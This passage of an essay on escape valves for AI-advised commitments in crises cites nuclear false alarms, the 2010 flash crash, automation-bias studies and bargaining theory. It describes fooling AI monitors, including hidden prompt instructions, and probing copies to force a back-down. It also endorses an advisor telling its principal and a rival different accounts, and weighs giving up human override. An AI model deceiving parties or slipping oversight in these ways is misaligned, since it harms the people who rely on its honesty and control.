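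According to Podvig, Petrov had several reasons. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely, even in a tense year, and that a real one would involve far more missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and had produced false alarms before. His main job was to refine its software, so he was well placed to judge it. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) says that the military had put the system into service before it was fully ready. Physics Today notes that ground-based radar, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual. Investigators reportedly concluded that the software had misread signals in difficult lighting.

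Podvig thinks it very unlikely that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though he is often credited with doing so. The alarm had probably reached the General Staff automatically, so Petrov could not have stopped it. His report came afterward and helped his superiors conclude that the alarm was false, which they would probably have done anyway. If they had believed the alarm, they would at most have sent the preliminary command and then waited for explosions on Soviet territory. This reasoning relies on how the procedure was meant to work, and very few Soviet documents about such incidents are available. Still, nobody has produced evidence that the General Staff was preparing to act.

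Petrov's judgment was good, but the procedure did not depend on it. Soviet planners had decided years earlier not to launch on a warning alone, so an officer could have believed the computer's false alarm without starting a war.

### Bombers on alert in June 1980

American officers had faced a similar problem three years earlier and did not dismiss it as readily. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs what happened from declassified documents, which give conflicting times for some events.

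At about 2.25 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two incoming missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Data that the command received directly from some of the sensors showed no attack, but within about two minutes it ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The air defence headquarters, NORAD, reported a minute later that no sensor had detected anything. The crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. More false numbers then appeared, including 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed. At 2.49 the duty officer at the Pentagon's command centre called a higher-level conference, although by one account everybody was already convinced the data were wrong. An airborne command post took off in the Pacific two minutes later. The episode lasted 33 minutes.

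Engineers traced the fault to a 47-cent computer chip that had been inserting the digit 2 into messages normally reporting zero missiles. When the chip failed again on 6 June, Strategic Air Command sent its crews back to their aircraft, even though everyone now knew the system was producing errors.

Starting engines is reversible, so the officers could reasonably do it while they checked. But their procedures covered how to respond to an attack and gave them no way to record that they did not trust the display. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* concludes that having a human in the loop guarantees little, and that the assumptions behind the procedures matter more. The false display was crude, and officers could compare it with the sensor data. An AI system's written assessment of the same situation might be much more persuasive, and NORAD might be unable to explain how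 the system had reached it.

### The flash crash of May 2010

In financial markets, automatic rules can cause damage before anyone has time to question them. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The two main market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

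At 2.32 p.m., on a day when investors were already nervous, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. The program's target was to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Tying sales to volume is normally a sensible way to avoid swamping the market, because high volume usually means there are plenty of buyers.

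That afternoon, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then passed them rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume without bringing in new buyers, and the program responded by selling faster. In the four and a half minutes before 2:45:28 p.m., the price fell by more than 5%. The program took about 20 minutes to sell its contracts. Once in the previous twelve months, the same investor had taken more than five hours to sell as many, using methods that, unlike the program, took account of price and time.

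At 2.45 and 28 seconds, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The exchange had set the rule in advance to apply when further orders threatened to push the price too far too quickly. During the pause, selling pressure eased and buyers began to return. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The exact effect of the pause can't be known, but the timing strongly suggests that it helped.

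This escape valve worked in conditions its designers had not foreseen, without anyone having to use discretion, because it was triggered by a symptom, a rapid price move, that many different causes can produce. Anna's lock could release for a tree only if she had thought of trees. A lock that released whenever the car slowed violently would cover trees, cows and holes in the road, though perhaps too late to help. The choice is therefore not limited to listed exceptions or a vague catch-all clause, since a precisely defined symptom can also cover events that nobody has imagined.

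The pause also did little harm, since it stopped every trader in that market at once and so gave no one an advantage. A government that halts its army has no such protection if its rival's army keeps moving.

The valve covered only one market, and the regulators describe a second collapse, in individual shares, that continued after the futures had begun to recover. Many trading firms had set their own systems to pause when prices moved sharply, so that staff could check what was happening. Each pause made sense for the firm that used it, but when many firms paused together, almost nobody was left to buy. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes before, some at a penny or at $100,000 a share, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Within weeks, regulators introduced coordinated pauses for individual shares. AI advisors that all withdraw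 to consult their principals at the first sign of trouble might cause a similar problem, if other parties were relying on them to answer.

### When the machine only advises

An AI advisor that leaves every decision to a person seems safer than a program that trades or launches by itself, but how much safer depends on how the person uses the advice. Psychologists call the tendency to rely too heavily on automated systems "automation bias", and the tendency to reject their advice even when it is good "algorithm aversion".

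Failing to control an automated system and overriding one can both kill people. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. People were in the loop each time, but Depp and Scharre say these operators did not fully understand the automated system and were not effectively in control of it. In 1988, the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian and the crew overrode the system.

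In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, for both tendencies. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under from nine countries who had attended university and had taken the same test in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

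The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

| | Cadets | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds where it was wrong (adjusted for age, practice scores and other differences) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

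The cadets were less than half as likely as the comparison group to make a mistake by following the AI. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for a less tested one, while the comparison group changed theirs at nearly the same rate for both.

Kahn and colleagues seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, so the last row is probably misread as widespread distrust of good advice. They analysed 2,108 easy rounds with AI advice. With 938 participants, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, one would expect about 2,080 if none were left out. A participant who was right the first time and had no reason to switch would then count as rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's own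 answer.

The difference in automation bias is more convincing, but it does not show that military training was the cause. The cadets took the test three years after the comparison group, when AI tools were much more familiar, and they knew more about AI. They were also better at the task, with 77% correct in practice compared with 52%. There were only two possible answers, so many people in the comparison group were close to guessing, and it is quite reasonable for someone who is guessing to follow an adviser. The statistical adjustment for practice scores should account for some of this.

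A crisis would be harder for the cadets than these rounds were, because here they had a guide that settled the question, and nobody has a guide to an event the advisor's designers did not foresee. The researchers also left out errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. An advisor that does not recognise a fallen tree would cause that kind of error.

Better advisors may also make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In a hypothetical case, an unreliable warning system makes ten errors a year and its wary operators catch 95% of them. An improved system makes one error a year, but its operators trust it and catch only half of its errors. Either way, an average of one error every two years gets through.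 Podvig gives the poor reputation of Soviet warning systems as one reason officers dismissed their alarms, so Petrov might have found it harder to doubt a system that had never been wrong.

### Rivals who want the valve to open

In most of these cases, no opponent was trying to influence whether the safeguard would work. The 1980 chip failure was an accident, not an attempt to get bombers into the air, and nobody chose the aircraft shapes in the West Point test to deceive. But an AI advisor in a dispute would face a rival who gains if the advisor backs down, and who would study what makes it back down.

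The senators who investigated the 1980 alarms noticed how confused the command centres had been, and feared that an enemy might feed in false data to cause the same confusion. Traders have already used false signals against each other. In 2016 Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, pleaded guilty in the United States to fraud and to placing orders he meant to cancel, which misled other traders' programs about supply and demand. He placed such orders on the day of the flash crash, and American authorities said he had contributed to the fall, though economists disagree about how much.

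A rival does not need to fake anything if the valve's terms are public. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. This gave anyone who feared being unable to sell a reason to sell before trading stopped. The rule shut the market on two of its first four days, the second time within half an hour of opening. The regulator then suspended the rule, saying it had tended to draw prices towards the threshold. Chinese shares were also falling for other reasons, so the rule may have caused only part of the rush to sell. The Chicago pause lasted five seconds, so traders had little reason to rush to sell before it began.

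## Proposals for escape valves in AI advisors

A rival may try to trigger an AI advisor's escape valve, so the designer should ask whether the rival can force it open. The designer should also ask whether the valve opens in crises that nobody listed in advance, and whether the rival can verify its limits. If Ben can't tell when Anna will be released from her commitment, he may treat it as one she can drop whenever she likes.

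| Kind of valve | Opens in unlisted surprises? | Can the rival force it open? | Can the rival verify its limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release on a stated event | Only if the event is a broad symptom | Not if causing the event costs more than it gains | Yes |
| Release at a fixed price | Yes, if the harm exceeds the price | Yes, if it can do more harm than the price | Only if the price is visible |
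| Expiry unless renewed | Yes, but only on the date | No, but it can wait | Yes |
| Delay before the commitment binds | Yes, but only during the delay | Not after the delay | Yes, if everyone uses the same register |
| Consent of a second party | Yes, if that party notices | By deceiving or buying that party | Partly, from that party's interests |
| A separate monitor | Yes, if it recognises the danger | By feeding it false alarms | With difficulty |

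None of these gets a clean yes, no, yes.

### Release on a stated event

Anna could set her lock to release in an earthquake above magnitude 7, as measured by a third country's seismographs. Neither she nor Ben could cause an earthquake to end her commitment. But the clause covers only earthquakes. A broader symptom would cover more, as the Chicago futures pause did. For a government, the symptom might be any event that kills more than a thousand people in a day. That would include disasters nobody had thought of, but also some that the rival could cause. The designer could exclude events the rival caused, but working out who caused a disaster may take longer than the crisis lasts.

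The rival can have some control over the trigger, as long as producing it would harm the rival more than the release would help. If Anna's lock opens only when a lorry lies across the road, Ben could overturn his own lorry to open it, but losing the lorry would be worse for him than swerving.

Someone also has to hold Anna to the terms. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, studies a government that promises to keep its exchange rate fixed except after unusually large economic shocks. He finds that this rule can often work better than either a permanently fixed rate or complete freedom to change it. But a government that decides for itself when the exception applies will use it whenever that is convenient. Obstfeld therefore turns to a second kind of escape clause, which the government may use at any time if it accepts a penalty.

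### Release at a fixed price

In 1992, Susanne Lohmann published the best-known model of an escape valve that carries a penalty for use, which she summarises in *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (2003). A government that sets monetary policy itself is tempted to create a little inflation to boost employment. Workers and firms expect this and raise wages and prices in advance, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. The government can avoid this by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. But such a banker will do too little in a severe recession, so the government keeps the power to overrule him, though it suffers political damage if it does.

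This simplified version uses invented numbers. The government's loss is the square of the gap between the stimulus it wants and the stimulus it gets, and overruling the banker carries a loss of 9. Left alone, the banker gives a third of what the government wants. In a mild recession, the government wants 3 and gets 1. The gap of 2 means a loss of 4, so the government doesn't overrule him. In a severe recession, it wants 9. If he gave 3, the gap of 6 would mean a loss of 36, and the government would overrule him. He therefore gives 6, which leaves a gap of 3 and a loss of exactly 9, and he keeps control. The government never has to overrule him, and nobody has to list the causes of severe recessions beforehand.

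An AI advisor could fill the central banker's role. It would take a firmer line than its principal, who could overrule it by accepting a known public penalty, and it would soften its position on its own when the stakes became extreme. Unlike a central bank responding to a recession, Anna faces an opponent who is trying to beat her, so this arrangement may suit her less well than it seems to.

Suppose Anna can break her lock open at any time by forfeiting a deposit of 100, and that she would lose 1,000 in a crash, as in the first version of chicken. If a tree falls, she breaks the lock and loses 100 instead of 1,000. But she would do the same if Ben stayed on the road. Ben can work this out, so the deposit doesn't deter him. A deposit of more than 1,000 would deter him, but then she wouldn't break the lock for a tree either.

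A priced exit works against a rival only if the price is higher than the harm the rival can do by refusing to yield, and lower than the harm of staying committed after a surprise. A trade dispute might fit. If failed talks would do a country 20 units of harm, an exit price of 50 keeps it firm. If an epidemic then makes its rival the only supplier of a vital medicine, raising the harm from failed talks to 200, the country can still abandon its commitment. In a nuclear crisis there is probably no such price, because the rival is already threatening the worst possible outcome.

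Obstfeld found a further problem that arises even when nobody is trying to force the exit. If workers expect a devaluation, they ask for higher wages, the higher wages cause unemployment, and the unemployment makes devaluing worth the political penalty. In one of his numerical examples, the same penalty can lead to two outcomes, depending on what people expect. The government either devalues 13.5% of the time and does better than it would with a rate that could never change, or devalues 44.6% of the time and does worse. A rival's allies and suppliers could put an AI advisor's principal in the same position by preparing for it to back down until standing firm becomes too damaging.

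The penalty for backing out also depends on who imposes it. Voters can impose a large one, but Lohmann thinks they can distinguish only a few situations. She suggests that French voters would have punished their government for leaving a fixed exchange rate with Germany even when German reunification justified it. Experts can make finer distinctions. From 1973 the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, announced a money supply target every year and often missed it, but it explained why to an audience of experts, and its reputation did not suffer. A principal could similarly let a panel of cleared experts judge whether its reason for backing out was real. That would make it harder to invent an excuse, although, as Lohmann says, experts are usually too few to inflict much of a penalty.

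### Commitments that expire

A principal can also make a commitment that lapses on a set date unless renewed. The principal then has to reassess the situation at each renewal. But Ben can see the date as easily as Anna can, so his obvious response is to wait until then.

Suppose Ben loses 6 if he yields and 1 for each week he holds out. At the end of every week, Anna renews her commitment with probability *r*, and if she fails to renew it, he gets his way. If he holds out, he can expect to wait 1/(1 − *r*) weeks. He therefore holds out at *r* = 0.8, when the expected wait is five weeks, but yields at *r* = 0.9, when it is ten. To make him yield, Anna has to persuade him that she will renew more than five times out of six, which is a milder form of the credibility problem she started with.

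It also matters whether the commitment lapses or continues when the principal is silent. If it lapses, a rival can end it by cutting the principal's communications. If it continues, a principal who has lost contact can't stop it. The crew of B-59 could not reach Moscow either. Giving a torpedo officer orders that expired at midnight would have been safer than giving him standing orders, but the expiry would have made no difference before midnight.

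### A delay before the commitment binds

An expiry date limits how long a mistake can last, while a waiting period gives the parties a chance to catch it before it takes effect. The most detailed waiting-period proposal is the Boomerang protocol, named after a version of the game of chicken in which the steering wheel, once thrown, comes back to the driver, who has one chance to catch it.

Under one proposal, all parties publish their commitments on a shared, timestamped register, which could be a blockchain or an international body. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay. Before the delay ends, each party submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment, then reveals it afterwards. A party may make its decision conditional on another party's only if the other party's commitment was due to bind first.

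Suppose Anna commits to driving straight, and Ben commits a second later, before he has seen her message. In ordinary chicken they would crash. Under the protocol, the register shows that Ben was second, so he can submit "withdraw if Anna keeps hers". She submits "keep", and he swerves. The decisions are sealed because otherwise each would hurry to reveal an irrevocable "keep", and the race would start again. For the same reason, anyone who learns a decision early can cancel that commitment, so Anna would be foolish to show hers to Ben. Another rule lets the earlier party make their decision depend on the later party's. If Ben finds a deal both prefer, such as paying Anna a small sum for both to stop, she can withdraw on condition that he goes through with it.

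By settling which of two AI systems has to be flexible, the protocol addresses a problem that the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, raises in a research agenda. Before either system can check what the other has done, each might bind a successor to demand 60% of something. Each could promise to drop its demand if the two prove incompatible, but the other might then exploit that promise by asking for a lot.

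However, a register that delays commitments still settles conflicts in favour of whoever was faster, so parties still have an incentive to commit early and think hastily. Ben may also refuse his part and submit "keep" regardless, perhaps to build a reputation. Parties can also commit somewhere else. A government that wants to bind itself today will not use a register that makes it wait until tomorrow unless other governments ignore or penalise commitments made elsewhere. The delay also has to suit the crisis, since a minute would be long enough for two trading programs but too short for two cabinets.

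### The consent of a second party

A commitment can require a second party's agreement before anyone carries it out, to prevent following through when that would be a mistake, or before anyone gives it up, to prevent abandoning it when it should be kept.

Requiring an officer's consent before a strike is carried out guards against acting on a false alarm. If the advisor and the officer would each approve a strike in one out of ten false alarms, and their errors were independent, both would approve it in one out of a hundred. If both rely on the same faulty radar, the figure stays close to one in ten. An officer who reads only the advisor's summary adds very little protection. Requiring two approvals also makes it somewhat less certain that a justified threat will be carried out. If each would approve a justified strike 95% of the time, again with independent errors, both would approve it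 about 90% of the time.

Requiring a third party's consent to release someone from a commitment guards against giving in too easily, but its value depends on who must consent. In Schelling's house sale, the third party would have sold his consent for a modest sum. In Lohmann's account of the Bundesbank, Germany's regional governments had to consent because changing the bank's legal status needed the agreement of the chamber of parliament they controlled. They were not especially interested in inflation, but they guarded their right to appoint members of the bank's council. The central government still got most of the changes it wanted in 1957 and 1992, after delays and political damage.

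A principal could choose an ally who would suffer if the principal backed down without good reason, but would suffer more from a disaster. In a dispute over a strait, that might be a country whose trade passes through it. The rival can judge such an ally's interests from a map, without reading any code, which is an advantage over most ways of making an AI commitment believable. But the ally has to be awake, reachable and honest about its reasons, and it may ask for something in return.

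### Making a failed threat less destructive

All of these valves let a party out of its commitment, which gives the rival some reason to hope that it will back out. Another approach keeps the commitment in place and changes what happens when it fails.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it. Both countries would send armies by default, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one.

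| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If neither country had an army, the payoffs would be the same, except that conflicting demands would give each country 1 instead of leading to war. So the two parliaments jointly instruct their commissions to leave the armies at home and to treat conflicting demands as if they were still worth −3. Because the commissions are using the same numbers as before, they should demand or refrain as they would have with armies, and the only difference is that conflicting demands don't lead to war.

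This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves nobody worse off however the parties would otherwise have bargained. The parliaments don't need to predict what their commissions will do or agree on what is fair. For example, if each commission made its demand a quarter of the time, there would be war one time in sixteen, and each country would average 0.75, compared with 1 under the new instructions.

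However, the method requires each parliament to make its instruction conditional on the other's. Otherwise, one of them could still send an army. The commissions must ignore any option that is always worse than another, and must play two games with the same structure in the same way. Above all, they must really act on values that their own countries don't hold, and the other side must be able to tell, because a commission that privately remembers that a clash is harmless will always demand the desert.

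A surrogate goal applies the idea to one side only. Baumann proposed it in 2017 as a way to deflect threats. Suppose a government builds an advisor that treats the loss of a certain empty lighthouse as slightly worse than the loss of a naval base. A rival who would have threatened the base now does better to threaten the lighthouse, which gets the same concession and is easier to destroy. If talks fail and the rival carries out the threat, the government loses the lighthouse instead of the base.

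The Center on Long-Term Risk stresses that the advisor must be about as likely to give in to threats against the lighthouse as it would have been to threats against the base. If it gives in less readily, the rival goes back to threatening the base. An agent may also be tempted to bargain harder once failure does less harm. For example, it might demand 60% whether or not its counterpart takes part in the scheme, but have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that the counterpart would not. Researchers disagree about whether an agent has to rule out that sort of change too. The agenda also reports an argument that surrogate goals work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitment, in which case nobody could add one in the middle of a crisis.

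Surrogate goals fit badly with human oversight. If the government can overrule the advisor, the rival has to consider what the government wants, and the government doesn't care about the lighthouse. To make the surrogate believable, the government would have to give up its power to step in, which is its most general escape valve. The surrogate could also become valuable unexpectedly, for example if refugees are sheltering in the lighthouse when the time comes to carry out the threat.

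### Changing the outcome without changing the negotiator

Some later versions don't require anyone to hold false values. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024), each party bargains as it would have anyway, but if the demands clash, both switch to a less harmful outcome that each has proposed. For instance, they might agree to honour the result of a simulated war. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the paper shows that under certain assumptions each party would choose such a scheme and would end up no worse off than if it had conceded everything. One assumption is roughly that a party does not expect others to punish it for taking part. The parties must also be able to verify what the others would have demanded without the scheme.

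Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, try to rely only on promises that outsiders can check after the event. In their example, two countries dispute a seaway opened by melting ice. If both announce a claim, each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If both send navies, each gets −10. The countries first promise to convert each possible pair of choices into a particular lottery over real actions. Then, instead of acting directly, they write their choices on slips of paper and reveal them together. A result worth *v* in the original dispute is now worth 0.6*v* + 2 on average. Each country therefore ranks the results as before and should write down what it would have done. No result is worse for either country, and most are better.

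If both write "navy", the formula gives each −4, though the paper's table lists −5.5. They can produce the −4 by tossing a coin to choose between two announcements and a real naval clash. This halves the risk of fighting in that case, but it requires two governments to go to war if the coin comes up tails. In principle, a court or fear for their reputations might hold them to that, but it is hard to imagine a cabinet doing it.

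*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a version of chicken in which a payment replaces the crash. In the original game, a crash gives each driver a payoff of −9, while two drivers who swerve get 3 each. In the new version, the drivers write down their moves but promise always to swerve in reality, so nobody gets hurt. If both have written "dare", each pays 12 to an outsider, which leaves them with −9, as if they had crashed. They sell the right to receive these payments in advance. If an outsider expects each driver to write "dare" one time in six, there is a 1 in 36 chance of receiving 24 in total, so the right is worth about 0.67, which the drivers split.

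This proposal assumes that the parties can pay any sum; otherwise I would call it the neatest of the proposals. Two firms might be able to pay as much as a failed merger would have cost them, but no government can pay as much as a nuclear war would cost it. Its payment would therefore be a smaller punishment than the war, and the other side would bargain harder. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tried several methods on 50,000 random games of each size and found that allowing payments made safe improvements much more common. Payments also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to adopt, since they could now argue about money.

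### A monitor that can call a halt

A designer could divide the advisor into a negotiator, which holds the position and cannot abandon it, and a monitor, which tracks events and can stop the committed action. The monitor takes no part in the bargaining and has no information about which side is winning. Because it can use judgment, it may recognise a development that nobody listed in advance.

A monitor that halts for anything likely to cause a crash will also halt for Ben's car, and he will drive accordingly. One remedy is for a halt to suspend the action without withdrawing the demand, with the commitment resuming once the danger has passed. Ben then gains only time. That is enough if he can use it, as the Belgians could have in August 1914, but in many disputes it is worth little.

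A rival can also fake emergencies. Suppose real emergencies occur in 1% of disputes, and the monitor detects 90% of them and raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary disputes without any interference. Nearly half of its alarms are then real. If a rival can fake an alarm in 20% of ordinary disputes, only about 4% of its alarms are real. Requiring two sources to agree raises that share to about 17% if the rival must deceive each one independently, but the monitor then detects only 81% of emergencies.

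Besides faking sensor readings, a rival could plant reports in the news sources that the monitor reads, or hide instructions to a language model in an ordinary document. It could stage a real emergency, say by sending a passenger ferry through the disputed waters. Or it could raise so many false alarms that the principal makes the monitor less sensitive, and then wait for a real emergency. The principal can make these methods less attractive by publicly committing to resume with a larger demand after a fake, provided that it can prove the fake.

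A more basic doubt is whether the two parts would stay separate. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* argues that a capable agent in a complicated world could hardly isolate parts of its reasoning well enough to rule out misusing a trustworthy-looking module. If the negotiator can influence what the monitor sees, it can produce its own excuse to stop. The rival will suspect this even when it isn't true. A monitor with its own sensors, built and run by a different organisation, would be more convincing than one that is part of the same program as the negotiator.

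### Public and secret valves

Anna would gain little by hiding her valve from Ben. A valve is most useful when it doesn't make Ben bolder, but secrecy won't do much to prevent that, because every driver in Anna's position has the same reason to fit one. Ben knows this, so when he sees a steering wheel on the road, he will assume the driver probably has another under the seat. Secrecy also hurts drivers who really have no valve, because Ben will suspect them too.

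An escape valve can still be useful if it is hidden from the public but shown to the rival, as Kennedy's secret assurance to the Soviets about the US missiles in Turkey was. If the rival doesn't know about it, the valve does nothing to calm them when they are looking for a way to end the crisis, and later commitments will be less credible if they discover it.

A public valve has the opposite weakness, since the rival can study it. The designer can publish only what the rival needs to know, which is that the valve won't open just because the rival refuses to yield, and keep secret which sensors the monitor relies on. The rival would still have to take the hidden part on trust.

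An advisor loyal to its principal has a reason to say that nobody can overrule it, whether or not that is true, because the principal gains if the rival believes it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld note in their 2026 paper that players in a game of chicken may claim to expect the result they prefer, so that they can say they intend to dare and the other player should swerve. A sensible rival will therefore give little weight to what the advisor says about itself.

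Training the advisor never to lie would make its statements more credible, but when asked about an escape valve, it would have to admit that one exists or refuse to answer, which the rival would take as an admission. Bluffing can also trap the principal, because if an advisor says in public that its principal cannot retreat, audience costs may turn the bluff into a real commitment. The principal should at least hear the truth about its own options for retreat, so the advisor has to tell its principal one thing and the rival another, and keep the two accounts separate.

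### Checking an AI system's commitments

A rival that doesn't trust what an advisor says might inspect the advisor itself. Early writers on AI imagined systems reading each other's source code. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* questions whether this would work for today's systems, which people train instead of writing line by line, and which may be as hard to read as a brain. It notes that researchers still can't fully explain the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons. One reader called the comparison unfair because researchers have the worm's wiring but not the strengths of its connections, whereas anyone with a copy of a neural network has both. Another suggested that systems could run copies of each other in invented situations and observe what the copies do.

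Running a copy of the advisor might be the best way to verify the limits of its escape valve, but a rival could also use it to learn how to force the valve open. A rival that can test the advisor ten thousand times can look for the false alarm that is easiest to stage and still makes the advisor back down. The jointly built arbitrator that the essay suggests would help, since it could run the tests and report only whether the commitment holds. The parties would have to pay for a system capable enough to catch them cheating, and agree that none of them had tampered with it.

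Even a perfect inspection of the advisor wouldn't give a rival all the information it needs. The essay warns that an agent could change something in its surroundings before being inspected, much as Anna might leave a spare wheel with a friend down the road. The rival must also know that the system it inspected is the one in charge, and that the principal can't quickly switch it off or replace it.

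Sauerberg and Oesterheld favour promises that leave visible evidence because they are easier to check. They observe that altered goals are especially hard to verify when decision-makers have a stake in the decision. But checking afterwards deters cheating only if someone is left to punish it, so it suits trade disputes far better than nuclear ones.

It is unclear whether better verification would make crises safer. Verification that needs cooperation should favour bargains over threats, because both sides want to prove that they will keep a bargain, while the target of a threat has little reason to help prove that the threat is real. But the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that if systems can read each other's decision procedures, aggressive commitments may also become more believable, and so more tempting. The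 effect probably depends largely on whether a party can be inspected without its consent and whether its rival can refuse to inspect it.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. At least on paper, the statement rules out the firmest commitment a state could make with a machine, which is to let it decide to launch. But the statement is not a treaty, and it neither defines control nor provides for inspections. The Soviet Perimeter system might well have complied, since people switched it on and people would have launched the missiles. An AI advisor that only makes recommendations would also comply, even if the president had ten minutes to decide and only one recommendation to go on.

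A person who can refuse to launch is the broadest escape valve, because people can respond to situations nobody wrote rules for. But the rival can frighten or mislead that person, and cannot check what he would do. If automation makes a threat more believable, as experiments with the British public suggest, each government has some reason to want an automatic system. Both would be in more danger if both had one, so a joint promise not to build them makes sense for the same reason as an agreement between two negotiators not to make public pledges.

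The lack of inspections may matter less when a government breaks the promise in order to make its threats more credible. The system can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it, so the government would have to reveal its own breach. A government with a different aim could keep the system secret. By its builders' account, the Soviet Union wanted Perimeter mainly to steady its own leaders, which did not require telling anyone.
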